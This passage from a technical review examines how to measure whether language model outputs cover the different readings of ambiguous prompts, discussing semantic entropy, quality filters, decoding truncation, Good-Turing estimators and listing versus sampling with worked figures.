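| Semantic entropy, original question | 0.549 |
| Clarification method, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 |
| Clarification method, clarifications by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Clarification method, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 |

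Semantic entropy did about as badly here as the number of answer groups did in the study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues. Clarifying the question helped considerably, but the gap between the last two rows shows that the result depends heavily on finding the right readings. The last figure probably overstates the method's performance, because annotators wrote several clarifications only for questions they had judged ambiguous. On a second dataset with deliberately obvious ambiguities, the method reached 0.813 with model-written clarifications.

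A model can score high on this test even if it follows only one reading of the original prompt. Suppose that Model A always follows the first reading unless someone specifies the second, in which case it gives ten other equally likely answers. The pooled answers to the two clarified prompts would have an entropy of 4.32 bits, compared with an average of 3.32 bits for each prompt separately. The difference of 1 bit correctly indicates two readings, but Model A's answers to the original prompt cover only the first.

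To measure coverage, an evaluator also needs samples from the original prompt. Subtracting the average entropy after clarification from the entropy of these samples can overstate coverage. For Model A the difference is $3.32 - 3.32 = 0$, which is right because every original response follows the first reading. But if the second reading had only one answer, the average after clarification would be $(3.32 + 0)/2 = 1.66$, and the difference would be 1.66 bits even though every original response still followed the first reading.

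This error occurs because the simple average gives both readings equal weight, whereas Model A follows only one. A safer method is to treat the answers to each clarified prompt as examples of that reading and match the original responses to those examples. The evaluator can then count the readings without subtracting entropies.

### Counting only valid outputs

A quality filter removes faulty responses before measuring variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the result "effective semantic diversity". For $K$ responses to one prompt, it is

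$$\frac{\text{number of different valid responses}}{K}$$

If a model writes 32 programs, of which 20 are valid and behave in eight different ways, its score is $8/32 = 0.25$.

The main test has 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each describes the format of the input and asks for a function that processes it, without specifying what the function should compute. A model writes 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it returns a value for every test input without an error. Two valid programs count as the same if all their outputs match.

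The comparison covered models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example responses, and preference tuning trains it to produce responses that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between preference-tuned models and the other two kinds on the programming tasks.

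| Measure | Compared with base models | Compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.29 | +0.77 |

Preference-tuned models rank last by embedding distance but first by effective diversity. Their valid programs were more repetitive than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning, by 1.31 standard deviations. But the preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more different ones in total.

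A second test used 100 creative writing prompts. GPT-4.1 mini scored the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

The table shows average scores out of 100 for four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with no examples in the prompt. DPO and PPO are preference-tuning methods.

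| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| PPO | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

The base model falls from first place to last when scores are filtered for quality. The other three have similar filtered scores, although their unfiltered scores differ by a factor of more than two.

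Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models also had higher effective diversity than supervised models on stories, by 1.54 standard deviations. The scores they list for individual models do not support this, since the preference-tuned version scored higher in only 10 of 21 comparisons across all the prompt formats and matched models. The story results are good evidence that ignoring quality exaggerates the loss of diversity from preference tuning, but not that preference tuning increases useful variety.

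Larger models had slightly higher effective diversity than smaller ones from the same family, on both programs and stories, whereas NoveltyBench's unfiltered counts were usually lower for larger models.

The paper also gives a formula that averages over pairs of programs, for comparing models with different numbers of valid outputs. As printed, it scores a pair as different if one program is valid and the other is not. Suppose a model writes 16 copies of one working program and 16 programs that crash. Of the 496 pairs, 256 combine a working program with a crashing one, so the score is 0.52. If the model replaced the crashing programs with more copies of the working one, the score would fall to 0. An evaluator should count a pair as different only if both programs are valid.

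A filter removes only incorrect responses. If all ten of Model A's answers are correct, they all pass and its score stays at 3.32 bits. The evaluator still has to group the valid responses by which reading of the prompt they reflect.

### What a filter can wrongly remove

A filter can also reject a correct answer to a legitimate reading. Applying three filters to the ten responses about Clay Matthews gives three different results:

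| Filter | Distinct answers left | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Accept only 91.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept 91.5 or 69.5 | 2 | 2 |

The second filter removes the wrong totals, but it also removes the only response about the elder player. Without a filter, the evaluator would overestimate the number of useful answers but count the readings correctly.

Many answer keys accept only one reading of an ambiguous question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a widely used trivia test, are ambiguous. Hou and colleagues found a problem in GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, in which "this" could refer to watching shows alone or to both activities in the problem. The answer key accepts only the second reading.

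Checking that a program runs requires no answer key, but it can still exclude a reasonable reading. One of Shypula and colleagues' tasks supplies lists of four numbers that look like two pairs of map coordinates, such as 35.68, 139.77, 51.15 and 359.82. A program that treated them as coordinates but rejected longitudes above 180 would crash on 359.82 and count as invalid, although its interpretation of the input is reasonable.

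A quality filter, such as a reward model, may give a good answer a low score because it follows an unusual reading. In the story formula, that answer would lose credit in every pair that includes it. Jain and colleagues argue that diversity and quality may appear to trade off because each is defined the same way for every task. For ambiguous prompts, the definition of quality also needs to depend on the reading.

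An evaluator can check each response against every clarified version of the prompt and keep it if it correctly answers any of them. Someone should also look through the rejected responses for readings that none of the clarified versions cover, because rejecting a single response can remove a rare reading entirely.

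## Readings that a limited sample misses

Even without a filter, an evaluator can miss a legitimate reading that the model rarely follows. NoveltyBench and many studies of uncertainty use ten responses per prompt, which is too few to find most rare readings.

### How often ten samples miss a reading

If a model follows a reading with probability $p$, the chance that none of $n$ independent samples follows it is $(1-p)^n$. At a probability of 0.05, ten samples miss the reading $0.95^{10} = 60\%$ of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs

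$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

which means 59 samples.

| Probability of the reading | Chance that ten samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11% | 14 |
| 0.10 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 299 |

Even a reading that the model follows 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of not appearing in ten samples. So if all ten responses follow one reading, the evaluator cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that a quarter of users receive responses that follow another.

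Over 97% of the correct queries that Llama 3 70B produced for AMBROSIA's attachment questions followed one reading. If each sample had a 3% chance of following the other reading on every question, ten samples would miss that reading 74% of the time.

With several readings, the average number missed is the sum of their separate chances of being absent:

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Suppose a model follows five readings in Zipf proportions, so that the second is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. These weights add up to $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} = 2.283$, so dividing each by 2.283 gives probabilities that sum to 1.

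| Reading | Probability | Chance that ten samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.438 | 0.3% |
| Second | 0.219 | 8.4% |
| Third | 0.146 | 20.6% |
| Fourth | 0.109 | 31.4% |
| Fifth | 0.088 | 40.0% |

The last column adds up to 1.01, so ten samples miss about one reading on average. They include all five readings only 26% of the time.

McCabe and colleagues use the same proportions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They expect ten samples to miss at least one class if there are more than four, because the rarest would then appear less than once on average. But even with four classes, when the rarest appears 1.2 times on average, ten samples miss it 28% of the time.

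A small sample can miss rare answers when most responses are alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. River metaphors made up 80.5% of them. Of the 37 different comparisons, 23 appeared in fewer than seven responses each. A random sample of ten responses would have about a 91% chance of missing a comparison that appears in seven of the 750. These comparisons are different answers to one reading of the prompt, but equally rare readings would be just as hard to find.

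### When decoding settings remove a reading

More samples help only if the reading can appear. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they kept.

Suppose the model is answering the request for horror films and thrillers and is about to write the condition. It gives a 92% probability to an opening bracket, which leads to the reading where the budget covers both genres. It gives 8% to the word "genre", which leads to the reading where the budget covers only thrillers. The table assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p, which is the usual order according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

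| Temperature | Truncation | Both genres | Thrillers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 92% | 8% |
| 1 | Top-k of 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 | Top-p of 0.95 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 | Top-p of 0.9 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.7 | Top-p of 0.95 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | Top-p of 0.9 | 84% | 16% |

With a top-p of 0.9, the bracket alone reaches the threshold, so no number of samples would produce the second reading. Without truncation, 36 samples would give a 95% chance of finding it. Lowering the temperature can also remove the reading by raising the bracket's probability above the top-p threshold.

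Top-p is most likely to remove a reading when the model assigns another reading a much higher probability, because it may then keep only one or two tokens. Top-k is riskier when many next tokens are plausible. A reading becomes unreachable only if truncation blocks every way of expressing it. In this example, the model could still have expressed the thrillers-only reading by putting extra brackets around the thriller condition, unless the opening bracket made that so unlikely that truncation would remove it at a later step.

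*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these settings would exclude the token a human writer had chosen. Across five open models run on fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, a top-k of 50 excluded 8.1% of the writers' tokens, a top-p of 0.9 excluded 8.0%, and a top-p of 0.95 excluded 3.9%. Many excluded tokens may have had synonyms that the settings kept, so these figures do not show how often the settings exclude a whole reading.

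The researchers also tested a rule that keeps every token above a fixed probability. With a threshold of 0.0003, it excluded 4.2% of the writers' tokens, compared with 8.8% for a top-p of 0.9 in the same analysis. It would also keep the 8% token in the film example. An evaluator should turn truncation off to measure everything a model might produce, but use the product's own settings to measure what users receive, and count any reading those settings remove as missing.

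### Estimating how much has not appeared

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, Alexander Steven Corbet wondered how many new species another two years would yield. Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. While working on German codes during the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a new species.

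The estimate uses singletons, the classes that appear exactly once. If there are $f_1$ singletons among $n$ samples, the chance that the next sample belongs to a new class is about $f_1/n$. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, retell Good's explanation. If one more sample is added, it belongs to a new class only if its class is a singleton in the enlarged set. Since the order of the samples does not matter, this is as likely for the last sample as for any other. The chance is therefore the number of singletons in the enlarged set divided by $n+1$, which is close to $f_1/n$.

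Subtracting this from 1 gives the Good-Turing coverage. If $k$ is the number of classes observed, dividing $k$ by the coverage gives an estimate of the total number of classes:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{k}{\hat{C}} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

The ten responses about Clay Matthews fell into four answer classes, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two classes contain only one response each, so the estimated coverage is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$ and the estimated number of classes is $4/0.8 = 5$.

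Other estimators give different totals for the same ten responses. The Chao1 estimator, which also uses the number of classes that appear twice ($f_2$), gives

$$k + \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 4 + 0.9 \times \frac{4}{2} = 5.8$$

A third method, the first-order jackknife, adds the number of singletons to the number of observed classes and gives 6. With so few responses, the choice of formula affects the estimate.

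These figures estimate the number of distinct answers, and the missing fifth class could easily be another wrong total for the younger player. Grouping the responses by player instead gives counts of 9 and 1, and a Good-Turing estimate of $2/0.9 = 2.2$ readings.

### Probability covered and readings covered

Good-Turing coverage estimates the total probability of the classes that have appeared, so it differs from recall, which is the share of classes that have appeared. In the Zipf example, ten samples miss 20% of the readings on average, but those readings have a combined probability of only 12%.

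A sample can cover most of the probability and still miss most of the readings. Suppose a model follows one reading 96% of the time and each of four others 1% of the time. If we draw ten samples, there is about a two-thirds chance that all ten follow the first reading. No reading then appears exactly once, so the estimated coverage is 1 and the estimated number of readings is also 1. The sample has covered 96% of the probability but only 20% of the readings.

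Dividing the number of observed classes by the coverage is a sensible way to estimate the total only if the classes are roughly equally likely. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, point out that Good did not use the coverage estimate to predict the number of species. They found that simple methods based on singletons tend to underestimate the total when classes are uneven and samples are small. Ambiguous prompts often have both problems, because a model may strongly prefer one reading and the evaluator may take only ten samples.

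McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of classes observed, but estimate it with the Good-Turing formula, which estimates the total probability of those classes. *Status of the Archaeal and Bacterial Census* notes that Good's coverage measures how well a sample captures the most abundant organisms, and uses a separate measure for the discovery of new groups.

The Good-Turing estimate is also slightly biased for small samples. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, $f_1/n$ is an unbiased estimate of the probability unseen after $n-1$ samples, not $n$. In the Zipf example with ten samples, the estimate averages 13.8%, while the true average is 11.9%. This error is smaller than the one from treating the unseen probability as the share of readings missed.

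Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used larger samples to try to predict how many classes of response a model could eventually produce. They gave nine models two open-ended prompts, each 1,000 times. One was "Name a possible LLM application and explain why." They grouped similar responses by embedding distance and used a smoothed Good-Turing method to predict how many new groups would appear in another 100,000 responses to each prompt. For most models, the observed groups were about 23% of the estimated total. GPT-4o produced 165 of an estimated 714 groups of applications.

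Estimating how many valid answers a sample missed can reverse a ranking of models. When Li and colleagues asked models to name mathematical theorems, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 868 valid ones and GPT-4o produced 702. But GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, 1,189 compared with 1,064, because more of its theorems appeared only rarely in its answers.

The 23% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data on theorems and diseases, and it closely predicted the number of new items in the hidden part. However, the hidden part was at most three times as large as the data used for prediction, not 100 times. Chiu and Chao recommend extrapolating species counts to no more than two or three times the original sample size.

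Extrapolation also cannot restore readings that truncation has removed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a top-p of 0.9 reduced both the number of theorems observed and the estimated totals. These methods estimate how many classes a model would produce under the chosen settings, not how many legitimate readings a prompt has. An evaluator with a reference set can count the missing readings directly, and would use Good-Turing only to judge whether more samples are likely to reveal something new.

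### Why semantic entropy comes out too low

Semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's responses after grouping them by meaning, depends on the probability of each meaning. An evaluator usually does not know these probabilities, so the plug-in estimate replaces each one with the share of sampled responses in that class:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{c_i}{n} \log \frac{c_i}{n}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of responses in the $i$-th class. The plug-in estimate tends to be too low because it gives missing classes a probability of zero and divides their share among the classes that appeared. In the Zipf example, the true entropy is 2.06 bits, but the estimate from ten samples averages 1.73 bits.

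To correct this, McCabe and colleagues first estimate the number of classes. Their "hybrid" estimate is the larger of the Good-Turing total and a count based on how strongly the responses entail one another. This count equals the number of groups if responses entail each other perfectly within groups and not at all between them. Otherwise, it is usually not a whole number. If every response is the only one in its class, the Good-Turing formula would divide by zero, so the hybrid uses only the entailment-based count.

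The entropy calculation then scales down the observed frequencies to leave room for missing classes. If $\hat{S}$ is the estimated number of classes, the adjusted frequency of each class is $q_i = \frac{k}{\hat{S}} \cdot \frac{c_i}{n}$, and the estimated entropy is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i \log q_i}{1-(1-q_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the chance that a class with probability $q_i$ appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to rare classes, to make up for similarly rare classes that did not appear. For counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 and an estimated total of five classes, the adjusted frequencies are 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. The estimated entropy rises from 1.57 to 2.05 bits.

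McCabe and colleagues tested this with five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They compared estimates from ten samples against a benchmark semantic entropy, which they calculated from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities for those responses. The table shows the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column uses the same entropy correction with Good-Turing coverage alone.

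| Questions | Plug-in | Good-Turing correction | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the square root of the error fell from about 1.3 to 0.9. If the researchers used natural logarithms, 0.9 would put the effective number of classes off by a factor of about 2.4.

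The benchmark probably misses some classes too. A class with a probability of 1% is absent from 100 samples 37% of the time. McCabe and colleagues show that new information about the distribution levels off well before 100 samples. This finding supports using the benchmark to measure entropy more than using it to count classes, because a rare class adds very little to entropy.

The correction can also overestimate. For three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer almost every time, but a rare second answer happened to appear among the first ten samples, which made the hybrid estimate more than ten times too high.

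Even a perfect entropy estimate would not tell us how many readings there are. Schaeffer and colleagues converted the entropy of their metaphors into an effective number, which is the number of equally common comparisons that would have the same entropy. The effective number was 6.23, but the responses contained 37 different comparisons, most of them rare.

### How classifier mistakes create false singletons

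Good-Turing estimates depend heavily on singletons, the classes that contain only one response. These are also the classes most likely to result from a classifier's mistake, because a response wrongly separated from its class often ends up alone. The table starts with the counts from the Clay Matthews example and simulates a classifier wrongly moving responses out of the largest class.

| Responses wrongly separated | Class counts | Observed classes | Estimated classes |
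|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 5.0 |
| One | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Two | 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 10.0 |

Two mistakes raise the observed count by half but double the estimate. If the classifier made the opposite mistake and merged one of the original singletons with the largest class, the counts would be 7, 2 and 1, and the estimate would fall to 3.3. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly separating responses could make their entropy estimates too high, but they did not test how different grouping methods affect the results.

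Taking more samples produces more false singletons. Suppose a model always follows one reading, but the classifier wrongly puts 10% of the responses in classes of their own. The estimate would be 2.2 readings from 10 responses, 12.2 from 100, and 112 from 1,000.

Biologists have the same problem when DNA sequencing errors make a known species look like a new one. Chiu and Chao simulated communities of 2,000 species in which 10% of observations were such errors. The number of species seen only once kept rising as the sample grew, whereas without errors it eventually fell. An evaluator can look for the same pattern by plotting the number of readings seen only once against the number of responses.

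As a remedy, Chiu and Chao ignore the observed singletons and estimate their true number from the classes that appear two, three and four times. For DNA from viruses in pig faeces, this reduced the estimated number of types from 62,057 to 10,261. The formula does not work for the Clay Matthews counts because it divides by the numbers of classes that appear three and four times, which are both zero. With ten responses per prompt, it is simpler to have someone read every singleton and decide whether it belongs to an existing class.

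### What an evaluator should report

A count of readings means little without the number of samples and the decoding settings, including temperature, top-p and top-k. The evaluator should check which settings the software applied. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that a library's defaults can add truncation that the user did not request. *The One-Word Census* (2026) warns that providers do not all follow a requested temperature in the same way.

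A curve of classes against samples shows whether the count was still rising when sampling stopped. To draw it, the evaluator calculates the average number of classes in random subsets of $m$ responses:

$$D(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that a subset contains no response from the $i$-th class. For counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the curve is:

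| Responses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average classes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The tenth response adds 0.2 classes on average, which equals $f_1/n$, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next response belongs to a new class. The curve also allows a fairer comparison between studies with different sample sizes. If another model produced 3.6 classes in eight responses, it would match this one, even though this model's count after ten responses is 4. A flat curve does not prove that the list is complete, because a model that gives the same reading ten times produces a flat curve whether its other readings are absent or just rare.

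The evaluator can calculate an interval for an average score over many prompts by repeatedly drawing a new set of prompts at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. This interval shows how much the average might change with different prompts, but it does not correct for readings that ten samples tend to miss. Resampling the ten responses to one prompt works badly for class counts, because each class seen only once disappears from about 35% of the resamples and unseen classes cannot appear.

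An evaluator can also base the number of samples on how uncertain the estimate is. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate semantic entropy along with its variance, and continue sampling a prompt until the variance is low enough. Their method needed 59% as many samples as the standard one to detect false answers equally well. It also uses the probability of each response, where the model provides it. If the different responses seen have a combined probability of 0.97, everything unseen has a combined probability of at most 0.03. This limit is useful for short answers, but a long response can be worded in so many ways that even common readings consist of responses that each have a tiny probability.

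## Readings a model can list but does not sample

A reading that is missing from a model's samples may still appear if the evaluator requests a list of readings or repeatedly asks for a new one. The evaluator can also check how much probability the model gives to a particular reading. These methods can produce very different coverage scores for the same model and prompts.

### Ten samples against one list

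Saparina and Lapata compared sampling with listing on Qwen3 4B Instruct, before any training on ambiguity. For sampling, they pooled the answers from five or ten independent responses to a prompt that asked for one answer and did not mention ambiguity. For listing, they prompted the model to look for several readings, reason about them step by step and give up to five answers. They also tried the listing prompt without the request to reason. The table gives percentages for ambiguous questions.

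| Method | Abg-CoQA recall | Abg-CoQA precision | Abg-CoQA full coverage | AMBROSIA recall | AMBROSIA full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.0 | 62.6 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Five samples | 41.9 | 62.0 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 0 |
| Ten samples | 43.8 | 62.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 | 0 |
| List without reasoning | 41.5 | 43.0 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| List with reasoning | 58.5 | 42.6 | 35.8 | 23.8 | 2.3 |

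Listing with reasoning fully covered 44 of the 123 Abg-CoQA questions, compared with 23 for ten samples. Doubling the samples from five to ten covered only one more question, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap.

However, listing without reasoning did slightly worse than five samples. Most of the gain therefore came from reasoning about the ambiguity, which the sampling prompt did not request. A fairer test would ask for that reasoning and then a single answer in every independent sample. Without that test, we can't tell how much the model benefits from seeing its earlier answers as it writes the next one.

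Listing also had a cost. On unambiguous Abg-CoQA questions, precision was 67.8% with ten samples and 40.2% with listing.

The reported recall for a single answer, 35.0%, is higher than it should be. If every question had at least two reference answers and a response could match only one, recall couldn't exceed half of precision, or 31.3%. Some questions may have only one reference answer, since about 11% of Abg-CoQA's ambiguous questions have only one listed reply. The judge may also have matched a combined answer to several references. In either case, some of the full coverage on Abg-CoQA isn't evidence that the model noticed an ambiguity.

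On AMBROSIA, listing fully covered three of 131 questions and sampling covered none. This is partly because the model is weak at SQL. It answered only 56.3% of unambiguous questions correctly on its first attempt and 65.4% within five samples. But if ten samples had split evenly between two readings, and success on each were independent, the model would have covered both on about 43% of two-reading questions ($0.654^2$). The model must have either kept to one reading or been unable to write the query for the other.

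The output format also affects coverage. When Saparina and Lapata asked the model to state a reading with each answer, full coverage on Abg-CoQA rose from 35.8% to 45.5%. On AMBROSIA, full coverage barely changed, but recall on unambiguous questions fell from 58.3% to 22.0%. The small model evidently struggled to write correct SQL in this format, which would lower its coverage whether or not it had identified the readings.

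Saparina and Lapata also tried a longer procedure in which Qwen3 4B wrote a clarifying question, a much larger model wrote the replies different users might give, and Qwen3 4B answered once for each reply. This raised recall on AMBROSIA to 36.3% and full coverage to 8.4%, or 11 questions. But the larger model may have supplied readings that the smaller one had missed.

### Is the second reading absent from the distribution?

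Saparina and Lapata conclude that "ambiguity is not inherently captured in a model's output distribution". They point out that extra samples added little, and that the model never asked for clarification or acknowledged an ambiguity under the plain prompt. In their earlier work on AMBROSIA, they also found no advantage in taking several completions from beam search, which keeps the most likely sequences.

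The experiment is too narrow to support such a general conclusion. It tested one 4-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 0.7, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. These settings can hide a fairly common reading. If a reading depends on a token with 27% probability and the only alternative has 73%, the temperature raises the alternative to about 81%. That alone exceeds the top-p threshold, so the model would never sample the reading.

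The results therefore show what users of this model would receive under its recommended settings, but not what its full distribution contains. Even without truncation, raising the temperature might not add many readings. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that models still gave similar responses to open-ended prompts at high temperatures. They partly attribute this to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

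### Asking for a different answer

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting varied responses to NoveltyBench's 100 curated prompts. They collected eight responses per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, and used eight people's answers as a baseline.

- **Resampling.** The model receives the same prompt eight times, at a temperature of 1.
- **Paraphrasing.** Each request words the prompt differently.
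- **System prompt.** An added instruction describes the model as "a producer of unique answers".
- **In-context regeneration.** The evaluator asks for a different answer each time and keeps all the earlier answers in the conversation.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. With in-context regeneration, all three models gave roughly as many distinct answers as people did, and GPT-4o and Gemini also exceeded the human utility score. The models could evidently produce many answers they rarely gave in independent samples.

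Models that matched the human count did not necessarily give the same answers as people. Most of the prompts were also clear, so the extra answers rarely reflected new readings. A model asked for "a different answer" to an ambiguous prompt could give another answer under the same reading, so an evaluator who wants different readings should ask for a different way of understanding the request.

Paraphrasing has a further problem with ambiguous prompts, because rewording a sentence can settle what it means. Liu and colleagues used this effect to detect ambiguity. They had InstructGPT write five paraphrases of each of 200 political claims. A classifier then labelled whether the claim entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards each paraphrase. They counted a claim as ambiguous if any paraphrase received more than one label.

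This method flagged 88.8% of the claims whose fact-checks mentioned an ambiguity. Only 12.4% of the flagged claims had such a fact-check, although some of the others were ambiguous in ways the fact-checkers had not mentioned. If samples from paraphrased prompts cover two readings, an evaluator should therefore check whether the paraphrases introduced the second one.

Troshin and colleagues used the GSM8K maths problems to compare independent sampling, listing and their intermediate method, which adds one response at a time. They measured arithmetic variety as the number of different steps divided by the total number of steps in a set of solutions.

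| Model and method | Solutions per problem | Mean accuracy | Different steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, independent | 4.77 | 91% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, list | 3.90 | 90% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, one at a time | 4.75 | 87% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, independent | 4.90 | 94% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, list | 3.58 | 92% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, one at a time | 4.96 | 73% | 59.3% |

The listing scores are higher partly because listing returned fewer solutions. If no step recurs within a solution, five identical solutions score 20% and three identical solutions score 33%. The one-at-a-time method is a fairer comparison because it returned about as many solutions as independent sampling. It still nearly doubled the share of different steps, though the 14B model's accuracy fell sharply. None of these scores measures readings, since each problem has one accepted answer and the solutions vary in how they reach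 it.

### Asking for probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several responses and the probability of each, as in "Tell 5 jokes with their probabilities". They argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical distribution, which should be closer to what it learned in pretraining.

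They also offer an explanation for why a model might rarely sample responses that it can list. People who rate responses tend to prefer familiar text. If $p$ is the base model's probability for a response and $q$ is the response's actual quality, the reward in their model is

$$\text{reward} = q + \alpha \log p + \text{noise}$$

A positive $\alpha$ means that typical text earns extra reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct to estimate $\alpha$, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

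Training on this reward changes the probabilities of equally good responses to

$$\text{new probability} \propto p^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose that the base model gives two equally good responses, one for each reading, probabilities of 70% and 30%. If $\gamma$ is 3, these become 93% and 7%, and ten samples would miss the second reading almost half the time.

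This is the same change as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$, so raising the temperature should largely reverse it. Yun and colleagues found that responses stay similar at high temperatures, which suggests that typicality is only part of the explanation.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. When asked directly to name US states, models mostly returned a few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for each state, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (0 means the two distributions are identical). Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling increased Coverage-N, which measures how many of the correct answers appear in N responses, on questions with many valid answers.

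Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from simply asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for many answers with the original verbalized sampling prompt on simple questions. The table shows the percentage of answers covered.

| Model and prompt | Up to 10 answers | Up to 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain list | 48.2% | 92.8% |
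| GPT-4o, verbalized sampling | 44.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama 8B, plain list | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Llama 8B, verbalized sampling | 44.1% | 89.3% |

The two prompts also differ in wording and position. When the researchers added a request for probabilities to the plain list prompt and changed little else, Llama's coverage at 100 answers rose slightly to 93.8%, while GPT-4o's fell to 87.2%. Asking for probabilities therefore does not consistently improve coverage.

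The probability a model states for an answer can also differ greatly from how often it gives that answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model to choose travel destinations. When asked repeatedly for one destination, the model gave almost no variety at a temperature of either 0.2 or 1. When asked once for a distribution, it listed 34 or 35 destinations with an entropy of about 4 bits, equivalent to roughly 16 equally likely choices. If a model assigns 30% to a reading in a list like this, an evaluator should not assume that 30% of users would receive it.

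### When "coverage" counts repeated answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3 8B to give several answers in one response. Their main test describes a patient's symptoms and asks for three plausible diagnoses. They define coverage for $K$ answers as

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\{a_i \text{ is correct}\}$$

This formula gives the share of answers that are correct, so it is closer to precision than to recall. In one example, the reference set has nine diagnoses. The model listed pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and only the last two are in the set. Its coverage by this formula is $2/3 = 0.67$, but its recall is $2/9 = 0.22$. If it had answered "pneumonia" three times, its coverage would rise to 1.0, while its recall would fall to 0.11.

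Puri and colleagues also measured what share of the three answers were different. Multiplying the two scores by three gives a rough estimate of how many different correct diagnoses each method found. The first model in the table learned only to give correct answers, and the second also learned to state its confidence.

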